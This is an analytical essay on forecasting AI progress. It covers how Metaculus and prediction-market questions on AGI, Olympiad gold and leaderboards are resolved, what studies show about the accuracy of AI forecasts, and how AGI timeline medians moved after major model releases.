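The organisers of the Loebner Prize last held the contest in 2019, without judges, and Metaculus opened a question about its silver medal the following January. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post, explains that a bot had to fool half of four judges to win silver, with each judge questioning a bot and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. In Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 for a medal from the defunct contest. The question resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

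An equivalent test would be enough to resolve the main question, but Metaculus' administrators have said that the test's judges should be reasonably well informed. The best-known recent result, which a trader on Manifold cited, falls short of that standard. Judges in that experiment took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for the human 73% of the time. But they were ordinary participants with no particular skill at identifying chatbots, and their conversations lasted five minutes.

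In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted every requirement for weakly general AI as met except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. His count is generous about the Turing test and the SAT. Models can now do the SAT maths, but developers train them on much of the web, and outsiders can't check whether the data included ten SAT exams.

Current models may well be able to learn the Atari game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Somebody would still have to run the Atari test with the specified controls and time limit, and developers have little commercial reason to do so.

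The stronger question has a similar problem. Leading models passed an average score of 90% on the Hendrycks questions some time ago, but developers rarely publish APPS scores any more. The Turing test and the Ferrari assembly task need a staged demonstration. The question can also resolve without one, either on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it could meet the criteria, or on a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses.

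A vague claim of AGI shouldn't be enough to resolve a question. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Brockman's remark is harder to judge under Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement, because someone has to decide whether he spoke for the company when he said "personally".

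Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October. For weakly general AI, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, but the 25th percentile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date can still be a valid forecast because the question will resolve to the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes much later. Forecasters were in effect giving a one-in-four chance that such a system had already appeared, although some may not have updated their forecasts.

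### Leaderboards that change

On Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, voters tend to favour long and neatly formatted ones. "Style control" is a statistical adjustment meant to remove this effect, and it can change which model ranks first. If the top model leads another by 5 points before the adjustment, and its longer answers account for 10 points of its rating, it falls to second place afterwards.

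Traders therefore need to know which setting a market uses. The rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* specify the overall text ranking with style control off, checked at noon Eastern time on 17 April 2026. If two models tie, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. A trader who had bought claude-opus-4-6-thinking would have lost a tie with claude-opus-4-6. If the site were down at noon, the market would stay open until the site came back.

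Even rules this detailed don't help if the leaderboard's operator changes the scoring. That happened to a Manifold market on when a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3. After trading began, the benchmark's organisers started comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second best, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, but one trader complained that people had bet on the leaderboard's original meaning.

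A model's score can depend heavily on the test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for the model with the standard software. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, the model scored 99.9%, according to AGI Society. A market on whether any model would reach 75% could resolve either way unless its rules named the software.

### One Olympiad, several answers

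In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve YES if either of them acknowledged that an AI had won gold.

Early in 2025, traders began arguing about OpenAI's o3 models. One thought gold on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another objected that the AI had to exist before the contest, since a later one might have learned the answers in training. Traders exchanged thousands of units of play money during the argument. Christiano then ruled that only the 2025 contest mattered and that the AI had to predate it. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* noted that he also wrote detailed terms for resolving the question.

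Metaculus took the opposite position on a similar question about the International Olympiad in Informatics. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) resolved with a date of 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest, so a result on older problems must have counted.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the new mathematics problems, enough for gold, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records. Those results meant different things in different markets:

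| Market | What had to happen | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Gold in 2025 by an AI built before the contest | Christiano or Yudkowsky |
| Manifold, the 2025 Olympiad | A gold-level score within human time limits, reported within a month | Reliable publications |
| Polymarket, gold medal in 2025 | An AI winning one of two named competitions | The competitions' organisers |

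Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* gives the terms of the second market. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* gives those of the third and names the competitions as the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge required developers to open-source their AI before the Olympiad began, so an unreleased model couldn't win it. Trading in the Polymarket contract totaled about $1 million, and the last trades listed by the market tracker Struct priced YES at 0.1 cents. A reader who saw only the title would have thought traders gave almost no chance to something two companies had done months earlier.

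### Time's Person of the Year

In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that people had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi, together about three times the volume Schwarz counted in markets on which lab would have the best model. The options included "AI", Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, but nobody had foreseen the magazine's wording.

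A buyer of "AI" could argue that the award was obviously about AI, though architects are people, not AI. Musk and Huang fit the description, but so do many others, and sharing a title may not count as winning it. A forecaster who predicted in November that *Time* would choose the people building AI could still have lost money by picking the wrong option.

### The price of a possible wrong ruling

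A price is therefore a forecast of how a particular judge will apply the question's wording. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the judge has a 10% chance of ruling incorrectly either way, YES wins if the event happens and the judge rules correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%), or if it doesn't happen and the judge rules incorrectly (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). The contract is worth 82 cents, and anyone who reads that price as the chance of the event underestimates it by 8 points.

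The distortion is proportionally much greater for unlikely events. With the same judge, a contract on an event with a 1% chance has a fair price of 10.8 cents. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 14 cents in May, which would correspond to a 5% chance with that judge. Even a judge who errs 2% of the time raises the fair price for a 1% event to about 3 cents.

Resolution errors often favor one answer. Strict resolution criteria make a false NO more likely than a false YES, while a contract that resolves on a developer's own claim makes a false YES more likely. In either case, the market price alone doesn't show whether traders doubt the technology or doubt that the question will be resolved correctly.

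### Tighter rules, panels and automated judges

*Mantic Monday* reports that Polymarket's staff say they are busy making rules clearer. More precise rules would have settled the Time market if anyone had anticipated the case that arose. But precise rules are also why the Olympiad contract stayed near zero after two gold-level results, and they tied the Myrnohrad market to one map. A clause that let the judge wait a day and consult a second source would probably have prevented the Myrnohrad payout, though it would have given the judge some discretion.

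Expert panels can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but traders have to trust the experts. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a commenter refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom they considered biased. The same objection applies to the Metaculus committee, since the question's author picks the other two members. Few AI questions have a pair like Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were better placed to convince people because they had made opposing predictions and a concession from the more sceptical one would be hard to dispute.

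Using language models to resolve questions is the only remedy with a measured error rate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome, and the system called in a fourth, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand and found four errors: two wrong yes/no answers and two questions the system should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

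That is good for a cheap system, but the questions were easy to judge because other agents had already discarded any they didn't rate as both very clear and very certain to be resolvable automatically. The system also caught only one of the three questions in the sample that should have been annulled. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, a check that is needed to resolve an AGI question.

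The agents may be more useful for deciding which questions need a person. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. At the expert's average of 13 minutes per question, checking those would take about 28 hours, compared with 325 hours for the whole set. But agents can also agree on a wrong answer, and three of them reading the altered map of Myrnohrad probably would have.

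## Accuracy on AI questions that have resolved

There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts on AI questions have been. Almost every detailed study concerns Metaculus, the most recent is from 2023, and most of the questions studied resolved before ChatGPT came out or soon afterwards.

### The first tournament and the first review

Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI, ran a forecasting tournament on 100 AI questions drawn from interviews and meant to be useful to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that the tournament attracted 2,700 predictions, about 27 per question, and that the community's average Brier score was 0.146. No later study gives the community such a good overall score on AI. But many of the questions were still open, and the score is hard to interpret without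 knowing how many had resolved.

In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed 259 AI questions on Metaculus. Of these, 64 had resolved in a way that showed whether AI was moving faster or slower than forecasters expected. They included 41 yes/no, 16 numeric and 7 date questions. For each question, Dillon used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through the question's lifetime, because the answer is often obvious by the end.

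On the yes/no questions the community scored 0.203, almost exactly what it would have scored on average if its probabilities had been right. However, the forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the 41 developments would happen, and only 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, so few would happen about 2.5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, and the figure rose to 25% when Dillon used the forecasts of more cautious members of the community (the 25th percentile). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later did its own analysis, called Dillon's evidence of a bias towards faster progress weak and inconclusive.

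The forecasts on numeric questions were more clearly miscalibrated. Eight of the 16 answers came out on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, so the errors had no consistent direction, but only two answers fell within the middle half of the forecast. A calibrated crowd would get about eight, and would get two or fewer about once in 480 attempts if the questions were independent. Both successes were counts of research papers, which a forecaster can predict fairly well by extending the recent trend. Some of the misses had little to do with AI. For example, Bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips, and on some benchmarks nobody had bothered to submit a better result.

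### Was Metaculus "near chance"?

In March 2023 an outside analyst found on Metaculus' track-record page that the community's score was 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across the whole site. Since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, the analyst concluded that the community's AI forecasts were close to random.

Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with a larger sample. The 0.237 came from only one of the site's several overlapping AI categories. Metaculus combined four categories, which gave 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numeric and date questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. (Dillon's mixed set also had 64 questions, by coincidence.) Lower scores are better in both rows.

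| Type of question | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numeric and date (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

"Near chance" could mean that the community might have got its score of 0.207 by luck. Suppose someone who knows nothing gives every question either 30% or 70%, and the outcomes are coin flips. To get the same score, that person has to be on the right side of 50% on about 71% of the questions. With 64 independent questions, this happens about once in 3,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. If the 64 questions carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, it would happen about once in 26 attempts, and luck would be harder to rule out.

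The critic's claim is stronger if "near chance" means that the forecasts weren't much use. A calibrated forecaster who answered every question with either 29% or 71% would score about 0.207, while one who answered with 15% or 85% would match the site-wide score. The community evidently knew something about AI, but it was much less sure of the answers than on other subjects. That may be because AI questions are harder, as Metaculus suspected, but the scores alone can't rule out weaker forecasting.

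A constant 50% is also a soft target, because most forecasting questions resolve no. Metaculus has put the share at 70% for its main feed, where the constant 30% forecast from the earlier example would score 0.21. AI questions resolved yes a little more often. In the March 2023 sample the share was 36.5%, and a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232. Measured against that, the community's 0.207 is an improvement of 11%, compared with 17% against a constant 50%. (The two samples overlap but aren't the same.)

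Nobody knew the 36.5% in advance. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* makes a fairer comparison, with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the questions that have already resolved. If *s* out of *n* earlier questions resolved yes, the forecast for the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In the AI categories this rule scored 0.248, barely better than a constant 50%, while the community scored 0.210. A version of the rule that moved steadily towards 0% or 100% as each question went on scored 0.285, worse than a constant 50%. So the community's advantage didn't come just from knowing that most questions resolve no.

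Metaculus did better on numeric and date questions, where its community beat the uninformed forecast by 44%. The uninformed forecast spreads its probability evenly over the question's range, so it would score 1/6, or 0.167, on average if answers were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. It actually scored 0.172, which is close, so the question writers don't seem to have weakened it by choosing overly wide ranges. A forecast that extends the recent trend would be a harder test, but Metaculus didn't report one.

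The Metaculus Prediction was clearly better than the community on yes/no questions but slightly worse on numeric ones, and worse by a larger margin on the log score. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus explained that the community was already overconfident on the worst numeric AI questions, and the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by pushing the community's forecasts away from the middle. The 0.182 figure is for the Metaculus Prediction, which has since been retired, so it doesn't show how accurate the median now on the site is.

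### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 on 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts. It used a log score, on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads the probability evenly gets zero.

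The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, but Mühlbacher pointed out that even a perfect forecast doesn't always do so. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because the rarer totals sometimes come up. Mühlbacher also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

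To look for bias, Open Philanthropy checked where each answer fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the answers should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median and so on. Over all the questions they roughly did. The picture changed when it separated them by subject:

- Scores on AI benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected.
- Computing power and the number of publications grew more slowly than they expected.
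- Economic indicators also came out slightly low, but the difference could easily be chance.

These results don't establish a bias that a reader could use to correct today's forecasts. Open Philanthropy was wary of concluding that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while the rest of the world lags behind. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. The error also ran in the opposite direction on Dillon's yes/no questions, where fewer AI developments happened than forecasters expected.

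Forecasts for questions about two years away did no worse than those for questions less than a year away. Having more forecasters didn't visibly improve accuracy either, though every question had between 25 and 100. Scores stayed below the site's usual level even when there was prize money. When forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high, with the answer more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

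### When a score is taken

Dillon scored forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's life, Open Philanthropy scored them at closing, and Metaculus scored them over the question's whole life. These scores shouldn't be compared, because forecasting usually gets easier as a question nears resolution. In 2023, Metaculus' track-record page showed how much scores depend on timing. The number of questions is in brackets.

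| Time of forecast | Community, AI | Community, all subjects | Metaculus Prediction, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.198 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.128 |
| 1 month before | 0.205 (40) | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.142 |
| 6 months before | 0.240 (21) | 0.127 (777) | 0.119 |
| 1 year before | 0.254 (13) | 0.145 (334) | 0.107 |

The community's year-ahead forecasts on AI questions scored no better than answering 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction seems to get more accurate the further ahead it forecasts, which can't be true in general. The rows contain different questions, since only questions that were open for at least a year can have a year-ahead forecast. With 13 such questions, one or two surprises would change either score a lot.

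### Questions resolved since 2024

No published score appears to isolate AI questions that resolved between 2024 and 2026 on Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi. The closest is for Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* scores resolved yes/no markets from the site's whole history by topic. The blogger Expertium had an AI model collect the markets, then excluded those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders.

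The study used a skill score of 1 − *B*/[*r*(1 − *r*)], where *B* is the Brier score and *r* is the share of the topic's markets that resolved yes. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who predicts *r* for every market scores 0. That baseline is harder to beat than it may seem, because real forecasters don't know *r* in advance. Markets can have several topics, so some appear in more than one row.

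| Topic | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
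| Sports | 3,412 | 41% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

AI ranks near the middle on early skill, at 42nd of 100 topics, level with sports and behind politics. Its scores are equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.18 soon after markets opened, 0.15 at the midpoint and 0.08 just before the end. In the study as a whole, markets that took about a year to resolve had almost no skill a few days after they opened.

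The study has a serious flaw, though. A reader pointed out that Expertium had filtered markets using facts that nobody knew at the time of the forecast, such as how soon a market would resolve and how many traders it would end up with. Expertium agreed, found the problem hard to fix and decided to take the post down. The ranking of topics may be more reliable than the scores, because the same filters applied to every topic. But the filters remove AI markets that resolve within days because of a surprise release.

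In March 2026, Manifold's *Calibration* page reported a Brier score of 0.173, based on about 91,000 sampled trades on yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. Manifold does not break this score down by subject. The score is averaged over trades rather than over time, so questions with more trades count more, and a bad bet counts in full even if someone corrects it a minute later.

Studies of the real-money exchanges are far larger, but they either omit AI or group it with unrelated subjects. Le's study covered 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025 and has no AI category. On Polymarket, technology launches went into "Other" with celebrity events and memes, a category that held 42.5% of the site's contracts. Kalshi's Brier scores by subject ranged from 0.119 for politics to 0.185 for sports. For Polymarket, *The Price is (Almost) Right* reports a skill score of 0.398 overall, 0.264 for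 sports and 0.565 for politics. The accuracy of AI contracts could plausibly fall near either end of these ranges.

Even if someone isolated the AI questions on these exchanges, the sample would be small. Dan Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, counted only "some dozens" of markets tracking AI. These would also be thinly traded, and an election study suggests that markets with little trading may be less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that Kalshi's prices beat the leading poll-based forecasts in the 2024 presidential race and in 19 Senate races. In 24 House races, where traders had staked less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model did better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better).

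The most useful attempt to compare the venues' accuracy on the same questions is a website by the programmer wasabipesto, described in *Calibration City*, a project page on a crowdfunding site. The programmer matched 931 markets across all four venues and found that no venue was best at everything, but Metaculus did best on scientific topics. The published summary has no separate result for AI.

### Easy contracts

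Near-certain contracts make a Brier score misleadingly good, as they did in Hypermind's comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi, and the effect can be large. Suppose an exchange lists eight companies in a market on who will have the best AI model. Two of them have a real chance, and traders price each at 50%. They price the other six at zero. The average Brier score over the eight contracts is 0.0625, which looks excellent even though the traders couldn't tell which of the two contenders would win.

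In real data, a good Brier score often partly reflects easy questions. On 7,661 Polymarket contracts collected in April 2026, prices had a Brier score of 0.025 a day before the close, but many of the contracts were on candidates who had almost no chance of winning. Manifold's topics show a milder version of this effect. By Expertium's figures, early prices on AI safety had a slightly better Brier score than early prices on OpenAI (0.164 against 0.172), but less than half the skill. Fewer AI safety markets resolved yes, so low forecasts were more likely to score well.

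Whole-site scores are a bad way to compare platforms. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* compares Metaculus' self-measured score of 0.111 with Manifold's 0.168, but the two sites ask different questions. wasabipesto long avoided showing overall scores because some platforms create dozens of near-identical markets a day, while others ask fewer and harder questions.

Forecasts can have a good Brier score but poor calibration. Of the six Kalshi subjects Le studied, politics had the best Brier score and by far the worst calibration, with prices off by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for sports. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but sat too close to 50%. Anyone ranking AI against other subjects would need to report both Brier scores and calibration.

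### Questions with a shared cause

A large number of resolved questions may contain only a few surprises. The 2024 presidential race is an extreme case, because forecasts were scored over many days but there was only one result. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, the market-based forecasts without a tight limit on stakes had average scores between 0.166 and 0.185, and the poll-based ones between 0.241 and 0.252. A market that put Donald Trump's chances at 59% every day would have scored 0.168, or 0.348 if he had lost.

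AI questions have the same weakness in a milder form, because their outcomes are often correlated. The usual remedy is to estimate the margin of error by resampling whole groups of related contracts instead of single ones. When *The Price is (Almost) Right* did this for Polymarket, the general pattern held, but the results for two of its time horizons were no longer statistically significant. In Le's data, grouping trades by event made the standard errors about 50 times larger. None of the Metaculus AI studies made such a correction, so their true margins of error are wider than they appear.

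### Questions that resolve early

A question such as "Will an AI do this by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose Metaculus opens 100 such questions at the start of 2026, each event has a 40% chance of happening, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the five years. Halfway through, 20 questions have resolved, all of them yes. A forecaster who said 40% each time has a Brier score of 0.36, and one who said 90% has 0.01, where lower is better. At the end of 2030, the first forecaster's score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.49, which is worse than random guessing.

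Dillon encountered this problem with 41 date questions, only seven of which had resolved. Six of those seven resolved earlier than the community predicted, so the resolved questions alone suggest that forecasters expected events too late. But the community had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and only two of those five had. With the open questions included, forecasters seemed, if anything, to expect events slightly too early.

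Delays in resolving questions can also bias a forecasting record. A person who had written many overdue AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 of them would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this hadn't happened. The safest method is to choose a group of questions when they open and score them only after every deadline has passed.

### Distant questions

By March 2023, 50 of the 199 AI questions in the outside analyst's sample had resolved. The average AI question was due to resolve 30 years after publication, so those 50 were mostly short-term questions. Across the whole site, only eight yes/no questions had forecasts from five years before they resolved. The community scored 0.278 on them, worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, but eight questions are too few to establish much. Only one AI question had a forecast from even three years before it resolved.

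Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across its AI questions wouldn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Its sample included questions about benchmarks, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Forecasters who are wrong about access to chips will probably be wrong about AGI too, but being right about chips may not be enough to predict AGI accurately.

Ryan Kidd, who gave $2,000 towards wasabipesto's website and wanted it to track forecasts of AI capabilities, had the same reservation. Kidd worried that the most important AI questions were long-range, and that a record of short markets that had already closed might not represent them. wasabipesto agreed that past performance might not carry over.

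## How AI timeline forecasts moved after major releases

Nobody can score Metaculus' two main AGI questions until they resolve, but both have forecast histories going back to 2020, and the way a forecast moves is some evidence of its quality. A crowd can err by changing its forecast with every new model and then changing it back, or by taking a year to account for what its members already know.

The table below gives the median forecasts for "weakly general" AI and for the stronger "general" AI, whose criteria include a robot assembling a model car. The earliest figures come from *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article in The Decoder, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Most later figures come from dated copies of Metaculus pages, such as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Longterm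 Wiki, an online reference site, keeps some of these copies.

| Date | Recent releases | Weakly general AI | General AI (25th to 75th percentile) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (mid-2020) | 2050, early in the year | About 50 years away | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| About spring 2022 | PaLM, Gato | Oct 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring or summer 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
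| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | – | Mid-2030 (Dec 2026 to Mar 2039) | Longterm Wiki |
| By Dec 2024 | o1 | Dec 2026 | Jan 2032 (Jul 2027 to Apr 2043) | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| Feb 2025 | o3-mini | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | – | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| Late Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
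| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 | – | 2033 (25% by 2029) | 80,000 Hours |
| Mar 2026 | – | Apr 2028 | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki; Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | – | Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

One archive index also lists the last page under 26 July, so the drop since June may have taken as little as five weeks.

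### From fifty years away to four

After GPT-3's release, the weak question's median seems to have fallen to about 2032 by autumn 2020, then risen to 2047 by October 2021, perhaps because no obvious successor had appeared.

The forecast date for general AI moved 26 years closer between spring 2022 and 2023. Another forecast had already shifted before ChatGPT, which came out in the middle of that period and is usually credited with the change. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines an older Metaculus question on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The question's probability climbed steeply between January and June 2022, when Google published PaLM, a large language model, and DeepMind published Gato, a single system that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The probability rose again after ChatGPT, and by autumn 2023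 it was consistently above 95%.

Since GPT-4's release in 2023, the median forecast date for general AI has moved earlier by a net 11 months, despite more than three years of rapid progress. It moved earlier around the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It then moved later by more than three years between February and October 2025, and earlier by more than two years after June 2026.

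The weak question's median forecast was two years away in December 2024, and still two years away in October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Repeatedly postponing the date like this can be reasonable. If forecasters think the event has a constant chance of about 29% a year, the median stays two years away until it happens. On that view, there was a 59% chance that the event would not happen in those 18 months.

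### Separating a release from its effect

A model release and a forecast shift in the same month may be unrelated. In a study mainly about bond prices, the economists Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast for general AI 15 trading days before and after each of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

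Thirty coin tosses would produce at least 17 heads about 29% of the time, so this result is little evidence that releases shorten timelines on average. Forecasters could have taken the releases into account without moving their dates earlier, because they already expect new models. A model that is only as good as expected gives them no reason to change the date, and a disappointing one should make it later.

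The 30 results also overlap. Each window lasts about six weeks, and 2025 had 16 release dates, so a typical window that year contained about two other releases. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out within a week in November 2025, so the study counts nearly the same movement three times.

News of a model can arrive before its release day. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) notes that Polymarket prices began to anticipate GPT-5 four days before its release. Traders can also react late. The chipmaker Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025, a week after the release of R1, the Chinese model that reporters blamed for the fall. Metaculus forecasters probably take longer to react than stock traders. A wide window around a release captures their delayed reactions but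 also includes more unrelated news.

A proper event study of the median would use individual forecasts, so that it could track people who forecast both before and after a release separately from those who joined in between. It would use the same aggregation method throughout, not a mix of the median and the retired Metaculus Prediction. Where release windows overlap, it could estimate a separate effect for each day before and after a release and add together the effects that fall on the same day. It would also need a comparison with random dates to show how far the median drifts in an ordinary six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi handled overlapping windows this way and made a comparison with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years for bond yields, but not for the Metaculus median.

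Such a study should also cover more than one question. Around the 13 releases after which the forecast for general AI moved later, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Some of the moves to a later date may therefore reflect the criteria of the general AI question rather than slower expected progress in AI. However, nearly all of these increases in probability came in 2022 and 2023, before the probability got close to its ceiling.

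Bond prices are an outside check on whether the median's movements mean anything. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields on long-term US government bonds fell most around the releases that brought the AGI date closer. For 20-year bonds, the rank correlation between the change in yield and the change in the AGI date was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. With a window twice as long around each release, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Björkegren looked at 47 releases, including models anyone can download, and found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought the AGI date closer and those that pushed it back. The evidence that forecasters and bond traders react to the same news is therefore weak.

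### How much a rational forecast should move

A rational forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. Someone who is at 20% today and expects to be at 30% next month already has a reason to say 30%. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, advises forecasters who have a feeling about which way they will update next to treat it as evidence that they should update now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that today's value equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

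The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a forecast should move in total. Suppose a yes/no question starts at 20%. If that probability is right, the forecast has a 20% chance of ending at 100%, a squared distance of 0.64, and an 80% chance of ending at 0%, a squared distance of 0.04. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Since one rational move doesn't predict the next, the squares of all the moves must also add up to 0.16 on average, whether the news comes all at once or in a hundred pieces. For a starting probability *p*, this average total is *p*(1 − *p*).

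| Path of the forecast | Sum of squared moves |
|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 0.04 |
| 20% → 40% → 60% → 80% → 100% | 0.16 |
| 20% → 50% → 20% → 50% → 20% → 0% | 0.40 |
| 20% → 100% | 0.64 |
| 20% → 100% in 80 steps of one point | 0.008 |

A rational forecaster could follow any of these paths on a single question. Over many questions, though, an average well above 0.16 suggests that people are reacting to noise, and an average well below it suggests that they are updating too slowly. For questions that are still open, the benchmark is the fall in *p*(1 − *p*) so far.

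The test works on the probability that AGI arrives before a fixed deadline, but not on the median arrival date. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and next year's research will settle which, the median today is 2030, but the average of next year's possible medians is 2042. A rational forecaster should therefore expect the median to get later.

The published quartiles allow a rough check of whether forecasts moved more than a rational forecast would. In February 2025, forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 4 April 2030. Linear interpolation between the quartiles of later forecasts puts the chance of arrival by that date at about 38% in August 2025, 33% in October 2025, 32% in June 2026 and 44% in October 2026. The squared changes in this probability, *p*, add up to 0.031. For a rational forecast, that total should on average equal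 the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which was only about 0.004 (from 0.250 to 0.246).

The crowd's estimate moved roughly eight times as much as the benchmark, mostly by falling and then rising again. One question doesn't prove much, because forecasters can get strong evidence for one view and then for the opposite one. Still, this movement counts against the idea that Metaculus forecasters have simply been too slow to accept that AGI is near.

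### Underreaction or a run of surprises

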